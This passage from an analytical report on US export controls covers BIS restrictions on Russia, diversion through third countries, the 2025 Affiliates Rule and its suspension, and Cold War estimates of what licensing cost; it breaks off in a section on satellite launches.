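The disadvantage of a tariff code is that it has no performance threshold. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers, from the cheap chip in a washing machine to the expensive one in a server. A CCL entry could distinguish them by speed. BIS needed that distinction less for Russia than it does for China, because it intended to refuse most applications to export there.

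### Four reasons for restricting ordinary goods

BIS added goods to the Russia lists for different reasons, which require different evidence.

Some items need a license because restricting them puts pressure on another country's economy. In March 2022 BIS restricted exports of oil refining equipment to Russia, partly to reduce the income that pays for its war in Ukraine. A refinery pump may never come near a weapon, but this reasoning covers it because the refinery earns money. This approach is close to the economic warfare of the 1950s.

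**Luxury goods.** That same month BIS restricted spirits, tobacco, expensive clothing, jewelry, cars and antiques. These controls were meant to penalize wealthy supporters of the Russian government. They are best judged as sanctions because they had nothing to do with the goods' military use.

In May 2022 BIS began requiring licenses to export wood products, industrial engines, boilers, motors, fans, bulldozers and other goods to Russia, to weaken the industries that support the Russian military. As with the Kama River truck plant, the effect depends on what Russian factories can make themselves or buy from China.

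The most direct reason for a control is that Russia was using foreign chips, connectors and bearings in missiles and drones. This also became a reason to restrict kitchen appliances. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told senators in May 2022 that Ukrainians had found Russian military equipment full of chips taken from dishwashers and refrigerators.

A year later BIS added 1,224 tariff codes. Its industrial list then covered three entire chapters of the tariff schedule: machinery, electrical equipment, and optical, medical and measuring instruments. These chapters include machine tools, chips and rangefinders, but also dishwashers, sewing machines, toasters, hair dryers and eyeglass frames. Restricting whole chapters made it harder for shippers to hide a controlled product under a neighboring code, but it also restricted a lot of hospital equipment. In April 2024 BIS created a license exception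 for EAR99 medical devices.

Raimondo's account is a weak justification for controlling household appliances. Someone may well have taken a chip out of a dishwasher, but buying an appliance for a chip is expensive when distributors sell the part for a few dollars. Controlling appliances makes more sense as economic pressure, or as a way to simplify customs checks, than as a way to keep chips out of missiles.

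### What investigators found in Russian weapons

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, published one of the first large inventories of recovered parts. In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), Byrne, Somerville and colleagues examined components from 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles, drones and radios. They identified at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most from American companies.

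At least 80 of the 450 kinds of parts found in the Russian weapons, or about 18 percent, were subject to American export controls. Many of the others were ordinary parts also used in civilian products. The inventory is good evidence that Russian weapons depended on goods that a conventional control list would miss, but it reveals little about how well the 2022 controls worked, because Russian factories had built most of these weapons before the invasion.

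Finding a part in a recovered weapon also doesn't show how hard the part would be to replace. A designer may be able to swap a common capacitor for a Chinese one in an afternoon, whereas replacing a programmable chip can mean redesigning a circuit board and rewriting its software. Counting each as one foreign component makes them look equally important.

### The common high-priority list

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan used evidence from recovered weapons to draw up a shared list of the goods Russia most wanted, called the common high-priority list. They began publishing it in 2023, and by February 2024 it had 50 six-digit tariff codes in four tiers.

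| Tier | Codes | Goods | Why they matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | Guided weapons need them, Russia makes few, and few companies supply them |
| 2 | 5 | Other electronics, such as navigation receivers and some capacitors | Russia may make some of them but prefers foreign ones |
| 3 | 25 | More electronic parts, along with bearings, optics and other components | Weapons makers use them, and more suppliers sell them |
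| 4 | 16 | Equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools | Factories use them to make weapons and parts |

The list identified which goods banks, customs officers and exporters should check first. It added no license requirements, since existing rules already restricted these goods. For example, if a newly founded trading company in Central Asia orders a large number of chips in the first tier, the seller has good reason to ask who the final customer is.

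The ranking addressed a weakness of the Pentagon's Militarily Critical Technologies List, whose working groups could call a technology critical without comparing it with others. The ranking was also based on parts found in actual weapons. But investigators can find only the parts in weapons they recover, and the tariff codes still group harmless chips with important ones.

### Trade through third countries

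Goods can also reach Russia through countries that have not joined the controls. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov looked for signs of this in trade statistics. Their paper, *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), found that exports from the European Union, Britain and the United States to Russia fell sharply after March 2022, while exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose. The increase was larger for sanctioned goods than for others.

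That difference is the study's best evidence of diversion. If people in Kazakhstan had simply become richer, they should have bought more of both kinds. The added trade was large for these three small economies, but it replaced only a small part of the West's lost sales to Russia.

The results for military goods were worse. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues estimated that Russia's imports of high-priority battlefield goods from January to October 2023 were only about 10 percent below pre-sanctions levels. Many came through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

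The 10 percent figure measures money, so it probably understates the effect of the controls. If a middleman doubles the price of a chip, Russia can spend the same amount and get half as many. The figure also includes goods from Chinese manufacturers, which may be substitutes for Western products rather than diverted Western products. Even so, the figure suggests that the controls did not cut Russia off. They seem to have made these goods more expensive and harder to get, and the trade then moved to new routes and companies.

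### The Affiliates Rule

A company on the Entity List could use a similar method by setting up a new firm to do its buying. Before September 2025, restrictions on a listed company did not extend to its legally distinct subsidiaries, so BIS had to find each new firm and publish another rule to add it to the list.

On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent. It also applied to companies owned by parties on BIS's list of military end users or under certain Treasury sanctions. The Treasury had long used its own 50 percent test.

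Suppose companies A and B are on the Entity List. A's entry covers all goods and has a presumption of denial. B's covers only items on the CCL, and BIS decides applications case by case. Companies C, D and E are not on the list. The first two rows of the table follow an example that BIS gave in the Federal Register.

| Company | Owners | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| C | A 35%, B 15%, others 50% | Yes, because 35 + 15 = 50 |
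| D | C 50%, others 50% | Yes, because the rule covers C |
| E | A 40%, others 60% | No, but the exporter must investigate further |

C is subject to A's restrictions because the strictest restrictions on any of its listed owners apply. An exporter would need a license to sell C a refrigerator, and BIS would probably deny it. The result would be the same if A held 15 percent of C and B held 35 percent.

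More surprisingly, D is restricted too, even though A and B together have an indirect stake of only 25 percent in it. The rule does not multiply stakes down the chain, so D is restricted because C is restricted and holds half of it. If B sold a 1 percent stake in C to an unlisted investor, listed owners would hold only 49 percent of C, and neither C nor D would be restricted automatically. BIS could still list either one by name.

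Exporters are strictly liable, so they can face penalties even if they did not know who owned the buyer. If an exporter knows that a listed company has a stake in the buyer but not how large it is, the exporter must determine the size, get a license or find an exception before shipping. The rule does not cover companies in the United States, and foreign affiliates can ask BIS for an exclusion.

### The case for the rule

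BIS argued in its press release *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that the rule closed "a significant loophole." The Chinese telecoms company Huawei had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the Entity List restrictions in the summer of 2025, according to data from the research company WireScreen reported by The Wire China. That figure indicates the size of the gap, but not whether the subsidiaries were passing goods to Huawei.

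The smaller case of Shanghai Suochen, a Chinese maker of engineering software, gives better evidence. BIS listed the company in September 2025 for supplying China's military industry. Kharon, another research company, found unlisted subsidiaries further down the ownership chain that had done business for years with military customers, including the Chinese army. Kharon and WireScreen both sell the ownership research that the rule made necessary, so they had something to gain from it. But the findings about Suochen concern dealings with the military, not just shareholdings.

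BIS could have listed those subsidiaries individually. It argues for an automatic rule on the grounds that a listed company can register new firms faster than officials can investigate them. This argument is convincing for shell companies, but less so for a large business that has a listed shareholder but also its own factories and customers.

### The case against it

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, objected that the rule would mostly catch EAR99 and other lightly controlled goods. Many sensitive goods already need a license for China, so restricting a particular buyer has the most effect on ordinary goods. The association also pointed out that allied governments have no equivalent of the Entity List, so foreign competitors could fill the orders. By contrast, many of the main supplier countries adopted the Russia controls together.

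The association also disputed BIS's comparison with the Treasury's test. Treasury sanctions mainly bind Americans, but Commerce's controls still apply to American goods when they're resold abroad. So a Malaysian dealer reselling an American component to a Vietnamese factory would have to find out who owns the factory. The dealer might decide it's easier to stock a Japanese component.

The National Foreign Trade Council argued that the rule would be unfair to some subsidiaries. If BIS put a company under especially strict terms because it makes advanced chips, those terms would also apply to a half-owned subsidiary that makes no such chips. The council also warned that Chinese ownership records can be unreliable, and that taking them out of the country to support a license application may break local law. It asked BIS to publish a list of the affiliates it knew about, so that thousands of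 exporters wouldn't each have to do the same research.

The two sides also disagreed about how much trade the rule would affect. BIS estimated that it would receive 170 additional license applications a year from the Entity List change, 5 from the change for foreign-made goods, 30 for military end users and 55 for parties under sanctions. It subtracted 10 from the first year's total to account for a temporary license, leaving 250. The council said this estimate was much too low.

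WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 affected Chinese entities, compared with about 1,300 China-related parties already on the list. This works out to 80 newly restricted entities for every license application BIS expected. BIS's estimate could still be right, because WireScreen's count includes firms that have closed, and many of the rest may never buy American goods. It could also be right because exporters drop these customers instead of applying for licenses. In that case, lost sales and compliance costs would grow while the number of applications stayed low.

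The chip association proposed limiting the rule to listed companies that have a record of diverting goods to their affiliates or pose a significant risk of doing so. That would protect more of the ordinary trade, but a listed company with no such record could get goods through a new subsidiary until someone caught it.

### Nexperia and the suspension

The Dutch company Nexperia makes basic chips, such as diodes and transistors, that carmakers depend on. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. When BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, Nexperia (2024) announced that the license requirements did not apply to it or its subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule would have extended the requirements to Nexperia after a short transition period, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025).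 Nexperia called the measures "too broad and too heavy-handed," according to Bits&Chips' *Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions*.

The Dutch government seized control of Nexperia in late September 2025. American officials had warned that they would blacklist the company unless its Chinese owner was removed, according to Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*. China responded by halting exports of Nexperia's chips, and the car industry feared a shortage. The Dutch later gave control back. The Affiliates Rule was only one part of the dispute, but the case shows how pressure on a Chinese parent company can threaten the supply of ordinary goods in Europe.

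China had a stronger means of retaliation in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. On October 9, 2025, it announced broad new export controls on them. On October 30, President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping reached a deal in South Korea. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to suspend the new rare earth controls and let trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants resume, and the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. In an interview that Kharon quoted, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States suspended the rule in exchange for China suspending its rare earth licensing.

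The suspension began on November 10, 2025, after the rule had been in effect for six weeks. BIS gave exporters the relief they wanted, but their objections were not the reason. In its notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), BIS said it had not considered the public comments and would do so in later rulemaking. It also scheduled the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026.

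Days before that date, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Its notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026), along with its suspension of measures against 11 entities on a separate list (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*, 2026). China's commerce ministry attributed both of China's extensions to trade talks held in September. Unless BIS acts again, exporters will have to start applying the 50 percent test when the US suspension ends in January.

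## How much low-risk trade did Cold War licensing catch, and what did it cost?

In 1985 American companies exported about $62 billion of civilian manufactured goods under Commerce Department licenses, roughly 40 percent of the country's manufactured exports. Nearly all of the licensed goods went to allies and other non-communist countries.

The figures come from a National Academies panel chaired by Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff and director of the National Security Agency. Its 1987 report, usually called the Allen report, was the first to document how much ordinary trade the licensing system covered. The panel explained in the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* that it had to commission its own research. Commerce counted applications but did not check how much companies shipped under each license, and it had never studied what the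 controls cost.

### How much trade needed a license

Companies mostly used individual licenses, which each covered a particular sale, and distribution licenses, which let a company ship repeatedly to foreign customers that Commerce had approved in advance.

Merrill's *Operation and Effects of U.S. Export Licensing for National Security Purposes* describes how the panel's consultants arrived at $62 billion. Commerce approved individual licenses worth about $50 billion in fiscal 1985. The consultants subtracted $6.4 billion for re-exports, assumed that companies shipped 85 percent of the rest, and made a small deduction for goods controlled on foreign policy grounds, which left $36 billion. For distribution licenses, they used a survey in which companies reported exporting $3.7 billion under 109 licenses. About 650 of these licenses were in use, which implied a total of $22 billion. Other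 bulk licenses added $4 billion.

The distribution figure is the least certain of these. Commerce's own estimate was only $12 billion to $15 billion, but it left out documents filed electronically, which is how large exporters typically filed. Using Commerce's estimate would lower the total to between $52 billion and $55 billion, still about a third of manufactured exports.

The total was so large partly because one entry on the Commerce list, for electronic computing equipment, accounted for almost half of all individual licenses. Officials applied it to many products that contained a microprocessor but were not computers. In fiscal 1985 Commerce approved $26.1 billion of exports under this entry, although the United States exported only $15 billion of computers in calendar 1985.

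To find out how sensitive the licensed goods were, the consultants had Commerce's licensing officers classify 1,617 applications from one week in June 1986. The officers recorded how freely existing rules let companies sell each kind of item, ignoring where the shipment was going.

| Where the item could go under existing rules | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| To the Soviet bloc, without CoCom's approval | Just over a third |
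| To China, but not the Soviet bloc, without CoCom's approval | Just over a third |
| To approved Western buyers, under a distribution license | 20% |
| Nowhere without an individual license | 13% |

Only 3 percent of these applications were for shipments to the Soviet bloc, and 6.5 percent were for China.

In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, William Finan, an economic consultant to the panel, made a similar calculation by value. He included licensed sales by American companies' foreign affiliates, which brought the total to about $80 billion. He estimated that 97 percent of it went to Western destinations, meaning non-communist countries worldwide, and that 94 percent was below high criticality, his term for items that the rules did not allow to be shipped under a distribution license.

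Soviet agencies often bought goods through Western companies, so a sale to a Western country could still be risky. The 94 percent figure is therefore better evidence of low risk than the 97 percent figure. It relies on official categories rather than a test of what a Soviet factory could do with the goods, but the United States and its allies had adopted those categories themselves, so the panel did not invent a lenient standard.

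### What officials did with the applications

Companies filed 71,369 applications for individual licenses in fiscal 1981 and 122,606 in fiscal 1985. GAO's *Export Control Regulation Could Be Reduced Without Affecting National Security* (1982) reported that the government carefully examined fewer than 1 in 17 of the applications it processed.

A clerk should quickly approve an application to export a harmless product, but it is hard to see why the company had to apply. GAO found little justification for licensing the vast majority of low-technology products, even when the buyer was in a communist country. It considered licensing clearly necessary for high-technology products going to those countries, and for the know-how to design and make either kind of product.

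GAO's *Administration of Export Controls Under Export Administration Act* (1981) called a large part of the licensing system "simply a paper process." It said this process burdened exporters and left officials less time for the applications that mattered. GAO's *Licensing Data for Exports to Non-Communist Countries* (1984) estimated that the government could eliminate 26 to 38 percent of applications by dropping certain requirements.

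Officials rarely denied applications. In 1977 Commerce issued 50,737 licenses and denied 348 applications, according to GAO's *Administration of U.S. Export Licensing Should Be Consolidated To Be More Responsive* (1978). By the mid-1980s the denial rate was between 1 and 2 percent, and in the 1986 sample officials denied no applications for the least sensitive goods. These rates understate how restrictive the system was, because companies tended not to apply when they expected a refusal, and Commerce returned about one application in six without a decision, often to ask for more information.

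Delay was a more common problem than denial. Commerce reported an average processing time of 27 days, counted from the day it logged an application. Exporters waited an average of 54 days between mailing an application and getting an answer. Even by Commerce's count, about 5 percent of cases took more than 100 days. Japan's trade ministry usually answered within two or three days when the buyer was in a non-communist country, and it told companies early in their negotiations whether a sale was likely to be acceptable.

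Licenses to export the least sensitive goods to non-communist countries took about as long as licenses for the most sensitive ones. The exporter's size made more difference. Companies with fewer than 1,000 American employees waited 46 days on average for these licenses, while larger companies waited 35.

One exporter gave the panel a chronology of a license application that took 910 days, from March 1983 to November 1985. The company wanted to sell a $450,000 nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, an instrument that identifies chemical compounds, to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The spectrometer was not on the control list, but it needed a license because it contained microprocessors and 30-megabyte disk drives of a kind that factories in several countries were making by the million. Officials eventually approved the sale but never told the company what had worried them.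 While the application was pending, a German competitor sold several similar systems to Soviet bloc customers. The case was extreme, but it shows how a control on a component could delay the sale of an unlisted product that contained it.

### Why foreign companies avoided American parts

The United States was the only CoCom member that required re-export licenses, which gave foreign companies a reason to buy elsewhere. A West German company that built an American disk drive into a laboratory instrument might need an American license to sell the instrument to India, in addition to any West German license. If a Japanese drive worked equally well, the company could avoid the American license by buying that instead.

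Many foreign companies seem to have ignored the re-export licensing rule. American companies and their affiliates filed about 90 percent of re-export applications by value, although trade within American companies made up only 30 to 40 percent of exports. In three large CoCom countries, American affiliates filed 87 to 98 percent of the applications. Most CoCom governments refused to help enforce the rule because they considered it an intrusion on their sovereignty. It therefore mainly burdened American-owned companies and foreign buyers cautious enough to obey it.

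A dispute over a gas pipeline in 1982 made foreign buyers even more cautious. The Soviet Union was building a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply its compressors, which used rotors designed by General Electric. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which stopped General Electric from shipping rotors to the European companies.

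The Europeans could turn to a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, which was the only General Electric licensee with the facilities to make the rotors, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American licenses. Hardt and Gold (1982) explain in *Soviet Gas Pipeline* that the administration wanted to keep Alsthom from replacing the missing rotors.

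The order applied to contracts that European companies had already signed, for goods that were legal to export under their own laws. One member of the House of Lords pointed out that unemployment was close to 20 percent in Clydebank, the Scottish town where the compressor maker John Brown operated (Hansard, 1982). Britain and France used blocking statutes, which forbid local companies to obey another country's controls. French, British, Italian and West German companies defied the ban, and the United States cut them off from American oil and gas equipment in response. Europeans also complained that Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain, a major Soviet import, while asking them to give up equipment sales that mattered to them.

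Reagan withdrew the controls in November 1982, after the allies agreed to joint studies of trade with the East. Officials had predicted that the controls would delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee that they were unlikely to cause significant delay by themselves.

The pipeline ban was a foreign policy control whose main stated purpose was to punish Moscow for events in Poland, so it provides little evidence about the cost of licensing disk drives. But foreign managers learned from it that Washington could cancel a sale after they had signed the contract if the product used an American part or patent. By the late 1980s people in the trade were calling the result "de-Americanization," which meant designing American components out of products. Wallerstein and Snyder concede that the evidence for it was largely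 anecdotal.

The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that some of the anecdotes came from the Allen panel's European trip, where its members repeatedly heard that companies were switching suppliers. The panel also had a survey of 170 American companies. Over the previous year, 52 percent had lost sales primarily because of export controls, and 38 percent had customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier. Trade associations had sent out the questionnaire, and companies with grievances were probably more likely to return it. The percentages also count a company that lost one small order the same as one that lost half its business.

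In May 1985 Commerce began requiring foreign companies on distribution licenses to screen their customers, keep records and accept American inspections. Within a year the American exporters that Merrill surveyed had lost or removed 1,175 of their 3,686 foreign partners. Of the departures for which exporters gave a reason, half were unrelated to the new rules, and about 40 percent were due to the cost of compliance or a refusal to comply.

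Most of the former partners kept buying under other licenses. The exporters expected to lose $78.6 million of business over three years, or about $450 million if those surveyed were typical of all license holders. That is about $150 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $22 billion exported annually under these licenses. The figure leaves out partners who stayed on a license but bought less, and those still looking for another supplier. Even so, it suggests that a foreign company could strongly dislike the American rules and still find it worthwhile to buy from US exporters.

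The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in its 1983 update of *Technology and East-West Trade* that the pipeline controls had done real indirect damage, perhaps more important than the lost Soviet orders. But it thought the harshest critics exaggerated this damage, and it knew of no way to measure it.

### Where the figure of 188,000 jobs came from

Finan tried to measure the overall cost anyway. He asked how much the United States lost because its controls were stricter and slower than those of its allies, so he compared the existing controls with a uniform system across all CoCom countries, rather than with free trade.

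His only direct evidence came from analytic instruments, such as spectrometers. In April 1984 Commerce dropped its license requirement for about half the categories of these instruments, and about eight months later it brought most of the requirements back. The panel's consultants used 30 quarters of trade data to estimate an equation for American exports of the instruments to CoCom countries other than Canada:

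exports = a + b₁ × foreign industrial production + b₂ × exchange rate + b₃ × loosening + b₄ × tightening

The last two terms were variables that switched on when the rules changed. The consultants estimated that exports rose 7 percent above their expected level after Commerce loosened the rules, and fell 12 percent below it after Commerce tightened them. Finan used 10 percent, which is near the middle of those two figures.

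He then applied that rate to all trade with CoCom countries under individual licenses. He raised it to 12 to 13 percent for other non-communist countries because he judged from interviews that the controls did more harm there. He halved the rates for bulk licenses, which were easier to use. For goods that needed no application, he assumed a loss of one-tenth the rate for individual licenses, reasoning that American rules on re-exports and spare parts put off some of those customers too.

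The table reconstructs his calculation. It divides the $33 billion of exports under individual licenses among the destinations in proportion to the trade figures he used.

| Exports to non-communist countries | Trade ($ billion) | Assumed loss | Lost sales ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licenses, CoCom countries except Canada | 13.9 | 10% | 1.4 |
| Individual licenses, 15 countries under extra Pentagon review | 2.7 | 12.3% | 0.3 |
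| Individual licenses, other countries | 16.5 | 12.6% | 2.1 |
| Bulk licenses | 26 | About 5.7% | 1.5 |
| No application needed | 62 | 1% | 0.6 |
| **Total** | | | **5.9** |

The three rows for individual licenses add up to $3.8 billion.

Finan estimated lost sales to the Soviet bloc separately. Western Europe and Japan sold the bloc about $16 billion of manufactures in 1985, of which he assumed $14.4 billion needed no license. The United States had about 20 percent of world trade in manufactures. If the United States could have won half that share of the license-free market, it would have sold the bloc another $1.4 billion.

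Lost exports therefore came to $7.3 billion. At 25,800 jobs per billion dollars of exports, that gave 188,000 lost jobs. Finan then added half a billion dollars each for companies' administrative costs, reduced research spending, denied licenses and lost profits, which brought the total to $9.3 billion. He also assumed that each dollar of lost exports reduced national output by two dollars. With similar multipliers for research and denied licenses, the loss of output came to $17.1 billion.

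### Problems with the $9.3 billion

The $5.9 billion estimate for non-communist countries depends on the 10 percent rate. At 7 percent, it would be about $4.1 billion, and at 12 percent, about $7.1 billion.

Analytic instruments may also have been unusual. German and Japanese companies held two-thirds of the world market for nuclear magnetic resonance instruments, so a buyer who disliked American paperwork could easily go elsewhere. Civilian aircraft, engines and related equipment accounted for nearly a quarter of the value of individual licenses, and airlines had far fewer suppliers. Finan saw no clear reason to think the instruments were an extreme case, but he called his result an order-of-magnitude estimate.

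The evidence about the instruments is rather weak. A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and analysts usually want a value of about 2 before they trust the result. The t-statistic was 1.33 for the loosening and 1.82 for the tightening. Merrill treats both as statistically significant, which is defensible only if one assumes in advance that looser rules can't reduce exports and tighter rules can't increase them. The 12 percent drop also depends on just two quarters of data. Some customers may have bought early, while the rules were loose, and so had no need to buy in 1985, which would make the permanent effect smaller.

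Some of the items in the total should not have been added together. A company's profit is part of the price it charges, so adding the lost profit on a sale to the lost sale itself counts the same money twice. The Allen report's main table lists the half billion dollars as lost profit on sales by foreign affiliates, which would avoid most of the problem, but Finan's appendix describes it as also including profit on exports. His profit rate was 6.2 percent, and 6.2 percent of $7.3 billion is $0.45 billion, enough to account for almost the entire item. Adding the reduction in research spending also counts money twice, since companies pay for research out of their sales.

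Counting denied licenses is a different kind of mistake. The purpose of the system was to refuse to sell certain goods to the Soviet Union, and the United States would have denied licenses even if all its allies had run the same controls. The value of those licenses therefore does not measure what it lost by being stricter than its allies. Without the profits, research and denied licenses, the total is $7.8 billion.

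Finan also left out costs that could have been large. He had no figures for small companies that never tried to export, for foreign manufacturers that redesigned their products to avoid American parts, or for the long-term loss of customers' goodwill. He considered his estimate conservative for these reasons, and he may have been right. But he also counted other costs twice, and nobody knows whether the errors cancel out.

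The Allen panel published the estimate to show the rough size of the cost and said that it had not based its findings or recommendations on it. The Christian Science Monitor was less careful with the estimate, reporting in *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* that technology companies had lost $9.3 billion in sales, $2 billion more than Finan's estimate of lost exports.

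### Lost sales and economic loss

Even an accurate figure for lost exports would overstate the cost to the country. Suppose a company loses a $1 million order for an instrument. Its engineers, factory and materials can be used to make something else. If that is worth $850,000, the country has lost about $150,000.

Craig Elwell, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, explained in *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs* (2000) why the net loss from export controls is usually a fraction of the lost sales. Exporters lose business, but some of the goods are sold more cheaply to American buyers instead. The country also earns less to spend on imports, which hurts consumers but helps American companies that compete with imports. The total losses still exceed the gains.

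Elwell took that fraction from studies of other trade policies. Broad agreements among many countries changed national income by as much as 35 percent of the change in exports. The figure was typically 10 to 20 percent for policies that one country adopted alone, and about 5 percent for American sanctions against a few small economies. He had no direct evidence for export controls, so he used the whole range of 5 to 35 percent, though he thought the middle was more likely than the ends.

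Applied to Finan's $7.3 billion, that range gives a loss of about $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion a year. The 10 to 20 percent range, which gives $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion, may suit his estimate best because he was trying to measure the effect of America being stricter than its allies. Companies' administrative costs of half a billion dollars count in full, since the people who filled in license applications could have been doing other work. Adding them raises the full range to roughly $0.9 billion to $3.1 billion.

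For the 1990s, Elwell started from a 1995 study by the economist J. David Richardson, *Sizing Up U.S. Export Disincentives*. Richardson thought controls might have reduced US exports by $10 billion to $40 billion, most likely $21 billion to $27 billion, when total exports were $819 billion. Elwell converted this to an annual economic loss of $0.5 billion to $14 billion, most likely $2 billion to $4 billion. The highest figure was about 0.2 percent of national output.

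Richardson's central estimate of lost exports is about three times Finan's, although by the late 1990s Commerce was processing only 10,000 to 12,000 applications a year. American exports had grown a great deal in the meantime, and the two men used different methods, so the higher estimate isn't good evidence that controls had become more damaging.

Elwell's method assumes that workers move to other jobs and factories to other uses, which may take years for a machinist in a town with one large employer. Some economists also argue that controls slow innovation by denying high-technology companies the large markets they need to pay for research. Elwell doubted that this had much effect on long-run growth, because American output per person had risen by about 1.8 percent a year for 125 years, through many changes of trade policy. That is a reason to doubt large effects on the whole economy, but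 a particular industry, such as machine tools, could still have lost ground permanently.

### Richard Perle's reply

Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle, who oversaw export controls at the Pentagon, dismissed the Allen panel as "a group of largely interested parties" and complained of "a tremendous amount of unproven assertions." The panel's members included executives of Hewlett-Packard and of General Electric, which had been at the center of the pipeline dispute.

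Perle had a point about the executives, but the panel also included Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, and Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA who had released the agency's 1982 paper on Soviet acquisition of Western technology. The Pentagon had paid for part of the study, though Perle said the money came from an office whose former head disagreed with him about export controls. His complaint about unproven assertions was a fair criticism of Finan's estimate, but it applies less well to the licensing figures, many of which came from Commerce's files.

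The Heritage Foundation defended the controls in more detail. *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (Lichenstein 1987) pointed out that in 1984 the government denied national security licenses for only $58.2 million of goods, less than 0.03 percent of exports. Outright refusals were rare, and Finan's half billion dollars of denied licenses in 1985 looks surprisingly high by comparison. But most of the cost that companies complained about came from delay, paperwork and customers who went elsewhere, which a count of denials doesn't include.

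Lichenstein also argued that the length of the control list was irrelevant and that people who wanted a shorter one had not said which items to remove. The second point was partly true, since GAO had identified low-technology products as a category but left the Commerce and Defense Departments to decide which of them still needed careful examination.

He defended re-export controls by arguing that allied governments enforced their own rules poorly, citing the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale. That was a good reason to want a second check, but not to rely on one that most independent foreign companies ignored.

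### What the Pentagon thought it was saving

The Pentagon estimated the benefits of export controls in a 1985 study. Its analysts began with about 2,000 license applications, mainly ones the government had rejected in 1983 and 1984 for exports directly to the Soviet bloc. Military and technical experts picked out 79 involving important, up-to-date technology that Soviet engineers might copy. They estimated that approving those 79 sales would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years. The United States and its allies would have had to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion over the same period, or roughly $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion a year, to offset the Soviet gains.

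The Allen panel questioned these numbers. The analysts had not checked whether the Soviet Union could have bought the same technology elsewhere or whether it could have used it. They assumed that refusing a license kept the technology out permanently. The panel asked for the supporting data and did not receive it.

Supporters of controls more often quoted a much larger figure from the same study, $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The panel found nothing in the study's text to support it. As Lichenstein explains it, the figure was the cost to Western defense budgets of Soviet advances that used Western technology. It therefore reflects technology the Soviet Union had managed to get, not savings from the existing controls. If the figure was right, better controls might have been worth a great deal.

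Taken at face value, the saving of $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion a year is about the same size as the economic loss calculated above. But both numbers are too uncertain to establish whether the system as a whole was worthwhile, and they cover different trade. The savings come from 79 refusals to sell advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, while four-fifths of the lost exports in Finan's estimate would have gone to non-communist countries.

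If the government had kept the 79 refusals but stopped requiring licenses for exports to everyone else, Soviet agents would have ordered the same equipment through a company in Vienna. Advanced items therefore needed controls on exports to friendly countries as well. That reasoning gives little support to controls on low-risk goods. Just over a third of the applications in the 1986 sample were for items that any CoCom government could let its own companies sell to the Soviet bloc. Making an American company apply for a license to ship such an item to West Germany could not keep it from Moscow if a West German company was free to sell Moscow something similar.

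Supporters of broad licensing could plausibly argue that applications showed officials who was buying what, and that exempting simple goods would tempt exporters to mislabel advanced ones. But neither the Pentagon study nor Lichenstein's paper offers evidence of how often the applications helped officials discover a diversion.

There is some evidence that low-risk cases took time away from more important ones. American and foreign enforcement officials often complained to the Allen panel that Washington had them chasing widely available products instead. "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs," said a US Customs officer stationed abroad. In 1985, Congress ended some licensing of simple goods exported to close allies. Six months after the change took effect, 17 percent of the applications in the panel's sample were still for shipments that no longer needed a license. The Commerce Department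 processed them because it found that easier than sending them back.

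## What have broad controls cost industry since the Cold War?

Export controls cost American companies two kinds of sales. Some are sales the controls are meant to block, such as a missile guidance chip to the Chinese army. Others are sales nobody in Washington meant to prevent, such as parts that a French satellite builder stops buying to avoid US paperwork. Both losses look the same in company accounts, and most studies add them together. Only the unintended losses are a cost of controlling too much, because having any controls at all means losing some sales of the first kind.

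### Commercial satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed seconds after liftoff, destroying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite from the American company Space Systems/Loral. Insurers wanted outside experts to check China's explanation before covering more launches. Engineers from Loral and its rival Hughes reviewed it, and their findings reached Chinese officials without an export license. Rockets that launch satellites share much of their technology with long-range missiles, so members of Congress feared the engineers had helped China make its missiles more reliable.

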